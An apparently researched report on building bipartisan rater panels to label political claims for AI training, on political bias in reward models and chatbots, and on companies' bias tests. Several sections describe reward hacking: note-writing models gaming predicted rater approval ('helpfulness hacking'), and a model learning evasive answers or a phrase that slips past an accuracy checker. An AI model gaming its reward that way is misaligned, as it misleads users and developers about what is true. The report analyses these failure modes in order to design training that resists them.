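Random assignment is the best protection for a paid panel. Suppose that 5% of the conservatives in a large pool secretly work together, and the developer draws 12 conservatives at random for each claim. Five or more of them, enough for a veto, would land on the same panel only about once in 5,400 claims. If they made up 20% of the conservatives, this would happen on about 7% of claims. Fewer than five could still tip a close vote. Random assignment also means that raters will often get subjects they know little about, so they will need more time and money for research. Volunteers might skip such claims.

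X can't easily assign every rating, but it has added a check against manipulation. It recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it requested from contributors, leaving out those from people who chose to rate the note themselves, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the original score. Selvam and colleagues estimate that sampling 1% of users would require attackers to have 100 times as many accounts, raising their cost from about $30 to about $3,000 per note. They argue that sampling doesn't slow evaluation. But a small sample can differ from the full set of ratings by chance, so the check may also hold back some good notes.

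Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of a phone-verified account at about $3 a month, so stricter checks could help a lot. They would also exclude some honest people, perhaps more from whichever side trusts the company less. A developer who pays raters needs some proof of identity anyway, but identity checks can't stop real people from agreeing on how to vote.

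Capping each person's ratings prevents a few enthusiasts from dominating. The sample task needs 30,000 ratings for 1,000 claims, and each session covers 16 claims plus four gold questions. If raters could do 50 sessions each, 38 people could produce nearly all the labels, and each would judge up to 80% of the claims. With a limit of five sessions, the developer would need at least 375 people, and nobody would judge more than 8%. But raters would reach that limit just as they finished their 20th gold question, so the developer would lose the accurate ones as soon as it had identified them. A limit of ten sessions would be a reasonable compromise. X uses a gentler defense, recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and requiring more ratings for notes that then score too low.

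Delaying the publication of ratings, as X does for 48 hours, makes it harder for a group to see how a vote is going and adjust its tactics. But the delay also prevents outsiders from spotting manipulation while most people are reading the post. This drawback is small for training labels, because a developer can keep the ratings private until voting closes, then publish them before training begins so that critics have time to object.

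### Capture from above

None of these measures can stop an owner from changing the rules. Without altering any ratings, X could lower its threshold from 0.40 to 0.37 and would then display note A from the earlier example, which 80% of the right-leaning raters did not approve. An AI developer could get a similar result by redefining "conservative" or dismissing troublesome raters. A government could press for such changes through regulation or its rules for buying AI.

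X's owner, Elon Musk, has a conflict of interest because users write notes on his posts too. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no notes on 93.1% of the false midterm election claims it studied, including some that Musk had promoted. The agreement rule blocks most notes on divisive subjects, so this doesn't show that X interfered. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) gives an example in which Musk amplified claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. People and AI programs proposed corrections, but none won enough agreement.

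X sets the rules for judging notes and now also supplies many of them. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and it described the people gaining power over the program as hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta reported that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes, though these may not be the same accounts that Indicator counted.

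*Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) emphasizes that human raters still decide which notes appear. X has also released the code and prompts for its AI writer. CJR found numerous AI-written notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context, and raters had rejected every one. This check on errors is valuable, but raters can approve only what someone proposes, so a dominant writer still has a lot of influence over which posts receive corrections.

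Meta says that its community, not the company, decides what people write and rate, but the company controls the software that turns those ratings into a decision. To limit such power, an AI developer could require an outside board with members from both parties to approve any rule change. This would slow urgent repairs, such as closing a loophole that a group is already exploiting, so the developer could make those repairs immediately, provided that it published them and the board could reverse them.

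### Records that outsiders can check

Outsiders need different records to detect different kinds of interference.

| Possible interference | Record that would help reveal it |
|---|---|
| Changing the formula or threshold | Every version of the code, with a dated log of who changed what and why |
| Deleting or discounting ratings | All individual ratings under pseudonyms, including excluded ones and the reasons |
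| Packing the rater pool | Numbers of applicants, accepted raters and dismissed raters from each side, with their gold-question scores |
| Leaving out awkward claims | The full list of candidate claims and the selection rule |
| Supplying the content to be judged | A register of who operates each automated account |

Outside researchers could test X's system only because X publishes its scoring code and ratings. Truong and colleagues say that neither Meta nor TikTok, which runs a similar program, gives access to its data or algorithms. As the example of X's AI writers shows, open ratings can reveal that a few accounts write most of the notes, but not who operates those accounts.

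Open code also isn't enough by itself. When Twitter released code for its main feed, CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described it as highly redacted and incomplete. Outsiders should be able to run the published code on the published ratings and get the same truthfulness labels. A mismatch would be evidence of an error or undisclosed interference. The rater pool could still be biased even if the labels match, so the recruitment records matter too.

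Publishing the code and ratings can help manipulators. The Knight First Amendment Institute, discussing the feed code, argued that this risk does not in principle justify secrecy, because platforms can detect gaming and make their algorithms more resistant to it. A developer can also keep gold questions and upcoming claims secret until raters have finished with them.

Someone on a panel of a few hundred raters is easier to identify than one of X's 1.3 million, and could face harassment over an unpopular judgment. If pseudonyms don't protect raters enough, the developer could publish only the totals for each side and give the individual ratings to auditors whom both parties accept, though the public would then have to trust those auditors.

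## Turning the labels into a training signal

Once a developer has the labels, they train a reward model on them. Even if the labels are correct, the model can still be politically biased. In 2024, researchers found that reward models trained on uncontroversial facts scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones.

### A left lean from ordinary facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets. FEVER contains facts about people and things from Wikipedia, SciQ covers science, and TruthfulQA consists of questions likely to lead models to repeat falsehoods. For the fourth, the researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini write 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, on each dataset, which gave 12 combinations.

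The test for a lean used 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. The reward models scored every statement. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

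The gap varied by topic. Each figure below is the baseline gap from the researchers' regression plus the adjustment for that topic. A positive figure means right-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Gap for reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
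| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

These scores have no natural unit, so only their signs and relative sizes are informative. The largest Pythia model in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with these reward models. Still, a conservative who learned of the result could reasonably ask what a company's "truth training" does to its model.

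### What might cause the lean

Fulay and colleagues removed the political content they found in the datasets before training, and the lean still appeared. Such content would be the simplest explanation for the lean, but they found it in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change.

Style could also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalize the word. The researchers checked this with a much simpler model that learns only from runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets, so style may explain the result for the generated facts. But such a simple model can detect only crude patterns, and the AI model that wrote all the political statements may have given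 the two sides subtly different styles.

Part of the lean could also reflect the facts. If a left-leaning statement about climate change is closer to the science, a reward model that has learned some science should score it higher. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained to behave well will inevitably lean left. The differences between topics don't fit that view very well. The gap was largest on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty. General knowledge of science and the subjects Wikipedia covers can't settle the disputes over unions or the death penalty.

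The most plausible explanation is that the models had already learned political associations from their pretraining text. If that text tends to express established facts and left-leaning positions in similar language, training a model to favor those facts could also raise its scores for those positions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports the general idea.

Tests of base models, which are trained only to predict text, give mixed results. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that they were close to neutral but shifted clearly to the left after training to follow instructions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that their policy recommendations already leaned left, though less than those of chatbots. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) points out that studying a model's answers can't show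 where its opinions came from.

Neutral answers can also hide partisan associations inside a model. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base version of the open model Llama 3.1 8B with the chatbot trained from it. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the chatbot's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Across 84 prompts, scores on this pattern spanned a range of 1.75 in the base model but only 0.40 in the chatbot, whose answers were all balanced. The two models' scores are only roughly comparable because the pattern came from the chatbot. The pattern still remained in the chatbot after training, and amplifying it could produce partisan text.

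Tam also argues that many studies overstate the left lean because they force a model to agree or disagree, when it would otherwise describe both sides. The same doubt applies to reward models, which must score every statement.

A developer can make progress without settling the cause. The test pairs should be divided into those that differ about facts and those that differ only about values. A gap on the value pairs can't come from the truth of the statements, so the developer can treat it as an error and add a penalty for it during training:

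penalty = λ × (score of left statement − score of right statement)²

λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.8, the penalty is 0.16λ, and it falls to zero when the scores are equal. The developer shouldn't apply the penalty to pairs that differ about facts, because that would teach the reward model to score a true statement and a false one equally.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

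A developer can also train on what each side thinks of an answer. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 proposal for letting AI models write Community Notes, call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. An ordinary reward model gives an answer one score that blends all the raters together. Their version would first predict how different kinds of rater would respond, then combine the predictions with the Community Notes formula. The procedure would work as follows:

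1. Collect past ratings, along with each rater's viewpoint factor and leniency.
2. Train a model to predict how a particular rater would judge a particular note.
3. Have the main model write a new note, and predict how a varied group of raters would judge it.
4. Put those predictions into the Community Notes formula to get the note's expected helpfulness score.
5. Use that score as the reward, so that training makes high-scoring notes more likely.

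Suppose a draft's predicted ratings average 0.70 among raters on the left and 0.60 among raters on the right. The simplified formula used earlier gives it an expected score of (0.70 + 0.60)/2 − 0.20, or 0.45. A second draft with averages of 0.95 and 0.20 would score 0.375, so training would favor the first.

Most of this method already existed in *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which used predicted ratings to choose among AI-written notes but didn't train the model that wrote them. For each post, GPT-4o-mini combined existing notes into 100 candidates. A neural network trained on 2.1 million real ratings then predicted how a random jury of Community Notes raters would judge each candidate. Its inputs were 512 numbers representing the post's text, 512 representing the note's text, and two for the rater's viewpoint and leniency.

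The network gave probabilities for "helpful," "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful," and the researchers used them to draw each juror's rating at random. Always choosing the likeliest rating would have made nearly every note look too good. For example, if the probabilities are 60%, 15% and 25%, it would count every such juror as 1, although the average rating should be about 0.68.

In 70% of cases where several people wrote notes on the same post, the simulated jury picked the one that real raters found most helpful. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the chosen AI note to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. They also found it more helpful than a plain AI summary of the existing notes 61.5% of the time, so the jury seems to have added something beyond fluent writing.

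A note can get a high predicted rating and still be false. The network that predicts ratings processes the note's text but not the pages it links to, so its predictions can't reflect whether those sources support the note. De and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding candidates with new links, opinions or biased language. A model trained on the predicted score would be less constrained, and training would push it toward notes that the network rates too highly.

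This is the "helpfulness hacking" that Li and colleagues warn about, and they think it could become harder for raters to spot as models improve. As one remedy, they suggest having AI models debate before people rate a note. They also expect a model that only maximizes its predicted score to settle on a bland, inoffensive style. To prevent that, they suggest also rewarding notes that try new framing or research. Rewarding novelty is risky in a system meant to produce facts, however, so a developer would need to check that the new material is accurate.

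### Whether anyone has trained a model this way

X has come closest with its Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues described in September 2026. It uses a version of Grok called CN Grok, which X trained further on Community Notes data, including what people had previously found helpful, to improve its research, judgment and presentation. X also trained another version of Grok to predict whether raters will approve a note, and uses it to reject weak drafts. Miller and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the reward for CN Grok, so it isn't clear whether they simulated raters on each side, as Li and colleagues proposed.

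In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. This strong result may not be due entirely to the special training, because the system also uses an ordinary version of Grok, chooses posts that are likely to get a displayed note, filters its drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

Operators of AI writers face a similar pressure even when they don't train their systems on ratings. X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit per day based on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters find helpful minus the number they reject, divided by all the notes that count. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Operators therefore have a reason to adjust their systems until raters approve, whether or not the notes become more accurate.

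X has also tried using feedback to revise notes directly. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then rewrites as people rate them and suggest changes. X's Keith Coleman described this as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback," according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* found that the revisions raised helpfulness scores, but that suggestions from raters with extreme viewpoints helped less than others.

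Even so, X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, probably partly because they received too few ratings. The typical collaborative note had five raters, and Miller and colleagues say that a note effectively needs ten ratings to be displayed. Most people who rated the first version of a note didn't return to rate the second. A developer who revises answers in response to feedback should therefore plan to collect new ratings after each revision.

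Miller and colleagues note that X prohibits using its programming interface or its content to train a foundation or frontier model. Another company that wanted to copy X's approach would need X's permission or ratings from its own panel.

### How AI notes did with real raters

The best evidence on how real raters respond to AI corrections comes from a system with no special training on ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes an AI note writer that ran on X from November 2025 through January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was warranted and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together they received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

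The AI notes had higher average ratings than the human notes among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, but the advantage was much smaller on the right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers' model estimates the advantage at about 0.10 among neutral raters, 0.09 among left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Another version of the model, which uses each rater's exact viewpoint factor, implies that raters beyond about +0.55 preferred the human notes. The AI notes therefore did best with people in the middle, which is useful but falls short of appealing strongly to both sides.

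Raters praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes, and less often called the AI notes argumentative. But critics were about as likely to mark an AI note incorrect as a human one (24.0% and 22.6%). They were also more likely to say an AI note wasn't needed, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. So the AI notes' better ratings seem to come from sourcing and tone, not from raters finding fewer errors.

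Although the AI notes were rated better, X displayed only 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of this gap. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, while people could write one at any time. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The typical human note therefore collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the Community Notes formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

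To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how many notes would have been displayed was not.

By contrast, R Street found that X displayed AI notes at about twice the rate of human ones, and at nearly three times the rate for political notes (15.8% versus 5.7%). The results are compatible because the studies compared the AI notes with different sets of human notes.

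| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | Which human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.07% | 18.02% | Notes on posts where their AI also wrote one |
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% | All human notes on X |
| *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* | 14.1% | 9.0% | Human notes since Collaborative Notes began |

People write notes on all kinds of posts, including obscure ones that few raters see. AI writers choose posts from lists that X compiles from users' requests, so people have already shown interest in a correction. The human notes in Li and Bakker's study were on posts like these, and X displayed them at twice the rate of human notes in general. R Street's figures also cover 24 AI accounts, some of which may have been better than Li and Bakker's.

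A developer can learn more about the quality of the writing from the comparison on the same posts, while R Street's comparison measures how well the whole system chooses posts and writes notes. The late start also seems fixable. By June 2026, the Community Writer was submitting the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else had written one.

### Rewarding accuracy before approval

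The danger of training on approval is easiest to see in an example, which is invented. A user asks whether the number of restaurant jobs in a city fell in the year after a minimum wage increase. The state's payroll records show that it rose by 1%. The model could give any of these answers:

- **Blunt:** "No, it rose by 1%."
- **Evasive:** "Economists disagree about minimum wages, and the effects depend on many factors."
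- **Sourced:** "No. State payroll records show a 1% rise. They can't show whether jobs would have grown faster without the wage increase, and some restaurants did cut workers' hours."

The sourced answer gives the left the main fact and grants the right two points that are also true. Suppose the two sides approve of the answers at these rates:

| Answer | Left approval | Right approval | Lower side | Correct and responsive? | Reward with accuracy first |
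|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Evasive | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Sourced | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 |

If the reward is the approval of whichever side approves less, the evasive answer scores highest, and training will teach the model to dodge the question. Rewarding maximum equal approval would favor the same answer. Averaging the two sides' approval doesn't fix this, because the evasive and sourced answers tie at 0.7. Checking only for false statements might not catch the evasive answer either, since everything it says may be true.

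The developer should therefore require a correct and responsive answer before counting approval at all:

reward = c × (lower side's approval)

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and addresses the question, and 0 otherwise. The sourced answer now scores highest. The blunt answer still scores 0.3, more than any false or evasive answer can, so raters on the right can't veto the fact by disliking it. Approval only affects the ranking among answers that state the facts correctly.

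Adding a bonus for accuracy would be weaker than multiplying by accuracy. With a bonus of 0.2, the sourced answer would score 0.8, but a false answer that 85% of each side approved would score 0.85. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses multiplication for a similar reason. In part of its method, an unhelpful answer scores zero, however balanced it is.

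This rule depends on how well the developer can determine c. People can't check every answer during training, so software would have to split each answer into claims and compare them with the truthfulness labels. The software must also check the concessions, or the model could learn to please right-leaning raters by inventing examples of restaurants that cut hours.

Occasional random mistakes by the checker do little damage. If it wrongly passed 10% of evasive answers, their average reward would be 0.07, far below 0.6. A consistent mistake is much worse. If the checker always passed answers containing a particular evasive phrase, the model would probably learn to use that phrase and receive a reward of 0.7 every time. The developer should therefore have people from both sides regularly read a sample of the highest-scoring answers.

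A wrong label also does more harm under this rule, because it reduces the reward for a correct answer to zero. It therefore makes sense to apply the rule strictly only where the label is well supported, such as when raters from both sides agree and the process has been accurate on similar gold questions.

### What to do with unlabeled claims

Requiring agreement leaves many contested claims without a label. A Community Notes writer can stay silent when the evidence is too weak to support a correction, as Li and Bakker's system did for 6.9% of the posts it received. A chatbot has to respond when asked a question. The developer has three main options for training it.

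**Dropping the claim** avoids teaching the model a doubtful answer and takes no extra work. But the model will still answer questions about the subject, drawing on its original training text and its training on other claims. If those sources lean left, dropping the hardest political claims leaves the lean uncorrected where people will notice it.

**Train the model to state uncertainty.** This is right when the evidence is inconclusive, and wrong when the evidence is clear but one side's raters reject it. The developer also can't directly reward the right amount of confidence on a claim with no known answer. What it can do is practice on labeled claims, by asking the model for the probability p that a claim is true and using this reward:

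reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the model faces a group of similar claims, of which 60% are true. If it assigns each claim a probability of 80%, its average reward is 0.72. If it assigns 60%, the average is 0.76, so reporting its uncertainty honestly gets a higher reward. This habit may not carry over to unlabeled claims, but the developer can test whether it does with gold questions from subjects left out of training.

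**Subject experts can label claims that a divided panel can't.** Americans of both parties rated experts as fairly legitimate in Martel and colleagues' experiment. But using experts only when the panel disagrees gives them the final say on the most disputed claims, where Republicans are most likely to object. The developer should mark which labels came from experts, publish the share of those labels that went against each side, and compare the model's behavior when trained with and without them.

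The choice of option should depend on why the label is missing. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model should explain why. If the wording is unclear, the developer can rewrite the claim or drop it. If the evidence looks strong but the raters are divided, expert labels seem the best choice, even though they will reduce acceptance somewhat.

The divided ratings themselves may also be useful for training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and attached a description of the viewpoint to each example. When they later asked for "unbiased" writing, the model's responses to opposing requests were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same writing without the descriptions. Randomly mismatched descriptions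 gave no benefit.

A developer could similarly keep a judgment and tell the model whether liberals or conservatives had supplied it. But the original model scored 82.0% before the slanted training, and the descriptions reversed less than half of the drop in score, so they are no reason to collect slanted data. The experiment was also small, used an AI model as the grader, and measured even-handedness rather than truth.

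### Consistency training as a partial substitute

Developers can reduce some political bias without deciding which claims are true. Phan and colleagues compare a model's responses to matching requests about opposing subjects. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, instead criticizing particular movements and laws. Either answer might be defensible alone, but the difference between them suggests a double standard.

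Their method uses two kinds of reward, both from an AI judge. For tone, the researchers generate a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. The judge places the model's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward is highest at 3, the midpoint. They multiply this by a helpfulness score so that the model can't earn a reward by hedging. On a separate set of prompts, the judge rewards only direct, substantial help, whichever side the request favors.

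The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Its score for even treatment in tone and framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness on political requests rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading model they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a separate test of even-handedness that Anthropic published, its score rose from 82% to 98%. Different AI models graded the training and the main test, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned to score well with one particular grader.

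This is impressive for so little training, and nobody had to label any text as left or right. It also counts against a left lean being inevitable, because the model's policy preferences moved toward the center as well. But the method leaves open who decides what is balanced. If the AI-written left answer is mild and the right answer extreme, the midpoint will be too far right. Phan and colleagues checked for such asymmetry, but they didn't test answers that people had written and labeled. Their topics also come from American and other Western politics, and each test was a single exchange.

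A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Suppose a left-wing politician's claim about a vote count is true and a right-wing politician's is false. A model that responded to both with the same mixture of support and doubt would be consistent, but it would mislead people about both. Phan and colleagues say that their method affects only contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone, but much of the trouble with contested claims is that people disagree about what the consensus is.

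A developer should require the model to apply the same standard of evidence to factual claims whichever party they involve, even if its verdicts differ. One way is to write two versions of an invented case with identical evidence and the parties' names swapped. If the model assigns the claim a 90% probability of being true in one version and 60% in the other, the names have changed its judgment, and training can penalize the 30-point difference. This penalty doesn't require truthfulness labels, but a model that called every claim false would avoid it, so the developer still needs labeled claims to teach the model which ones are true.

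## Testing the trained model with both sides

Both sides might accept the panel, the rule for combining ratings and every published label, and still distrust the model. Users rarely see the labels. They see answers, which involve many choices that no truthfulness label covers, such as which fact comes first and how the model responds to someone who has just got a fact wrong. Training can also change answers on subjects that nobody labeled. The reward models described earlier learned uncontroversial facts and still favored left-leaning statements.

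A developer has to show the finished model's answers to people from both sides and ask what they think. This measures only acceptance, so the developer has to check accuracy separately.

### Maximum equal approval

The most useful attempt so far is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. The paper defines a politically neutral answer by how the two sides receive it, not by its content.

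Let s₁ be an answer's average approval among people on one side of an issue, and s₂ its average approval among people on the other. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer to the question would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer, which the researchers call the point of maximum equal approval, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂.

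Suppose a developer has four answers to choose from:

| Answer | s₁ | s₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

Answer C has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer B. Of the other three, B has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral answer. The researchers got similar results when they applied the lower-side rule to answers, choosing the one with the highest approval from the less satisfied side.

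The definition depends on who counts as a side. The researchers assumed two sides per issue, but they suggest a way to identify the sides from opinion data. If a developer allows four positions, any group that shares a view and makes up at least a quarter of the population would be guaranteed representation. A view would then qualify because enough people hold it, however weak the arguments for it. This standard is reasonable for questions of value but poor for questions of fact.

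### What people approved of

For each issue, the researchers adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favor of a policy to strongly against it. Each of the 200 questions got eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600 answers. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one with a paragraph of equal length for each side.

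Participants gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The scores below measure how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response." On this scale, 0 means strongly disagree, 0.5 means neither agree nor disagree, and 0.75 means agree, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of people approved.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
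|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 of 20 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

Switching GPT from its default to the balanced answer raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by only 0.03. Grok's default answers had almost no gap between liberal and conservative approval, but other answers usually pleased both sides more, and Grok reached the frontier on just one issue. Reporting only the gap would make Grok look as good as the balanced answers.

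A chatbot that gives balanced answers might lose users to one that simply agrees with them. On average, each side rated the balanced answers only about 0.06 lower than answers arguing its own position, a drop of under 10%. But the drop was 26% among conservatives on abortion, and 14% among liberals on shifting police funding to social services. The researchers attribute such large drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." Fairness ratings fell by only 2% or less on average, so some people seem to have judged an answer fair even though they would have preferred one that agreed with them.

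Approval also fell when the question was politically or emotionally charged. A developer who tests only with calm, survey-style questions will probably overestimate how well the model does with angry users.

The study has limits that matter for a company planning its own test. Participants all lived in the United States and read one short answer to somebody else's question, with the formatting removed, whereas real users can argue back. They didn't know which company made the model, and a conservative who approves of an anonymous answer might reject the same words from ChatGPT. The balanced answers came from a special two-stage procedure, so they show how much approval is achievable, not how any product behaves.

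The researchers sorted people by their position on each issue instead of by party. Their data support that choice, because opinions on labor unions and the death penalty barely followed the usual divide between liberals and conservatives.

### Why approval doesn't test truth

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values. For instance, they asked whether people favor a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. So the results can't show that people approve of accurate answers, or that answers with maximum equal approval are accurate.

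The researchers expect their standard to encourage accuracy because they think each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, so an answer that deceives will lose approval. This is a hypothesis they leave to future work. They also suspect that most disputes about facts are really disputes about which sources to trust and how to interpret them.

The argument is plausible where each side knows enough to spot the other's errors. It gives no protection against an error that both sides believe, and it can fail when one side dislikes the fact itself. In the earlier minimum wage example, both sides approved of the evasive answer equally, so it would have beaten two correct answers under this standard.

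An experiment could measure how often this happens. Researchers would take claims with well-established answers, write a correct, a false and an evasive response to each, and have both sides rate the responses. They could then count how often the correct response came closest to maximum equal approval. A low count would confirm that a developer has to require accuracy before considering approval, as the training rule in the previous section does.

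### Tests of perceived slant

Another approach is to ask people which way an answer leans. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare the slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Across 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Participants saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

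The agreement between parties is the strongest part of this result. If only Republicans had seen a left lean, that might have reflected their general distrust of AI companies. The result also fits the later approval scores, in which GPT had the widest gap between liberals and conservatives, although the models and methods differed.

The researchers found that instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. Developers can easily try this. But an answer can seem unslanted without being useful. A refusal to discuss abortion, for example, favors neither party, but Stray and colleagues point out that it would win little approval.

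Perceived slant is an even less reliable guide on factual questions. When the evidence supports one party's claim, a correct answer will favor that party, and readers may reasonably say so. A developer who trained the model to remove all perceived slant would teach it to state such facts less clearly.

### What the developers test

The companies' own tests use AI models as judges, which makes it cheap to grade thousands of answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as essays defending each party's health care policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately graded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

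| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The small Qwen model in the previous section reached 98% on this test. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with the standing instructions that their public chatbots receive, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Such instructions can noticeably change the results, so the ranking is not quite a fair comparison.

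A Claude grader might favor Claude's answers, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while people doing a similar task agreed only 85% of the time. Agreement between two AI graders makes favoritism less likely, but it can't show that Republicans and Democrats would give the same grades. The graders also had different weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but ignored the request.

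OpenAI looks for bias within single answers. As OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains, its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
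- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models, the worst of which averaged 0.138. Strongly charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the share among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 200 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones. The test leaves out web search, so it can't detect a slant in the sources ChatGPT finds.

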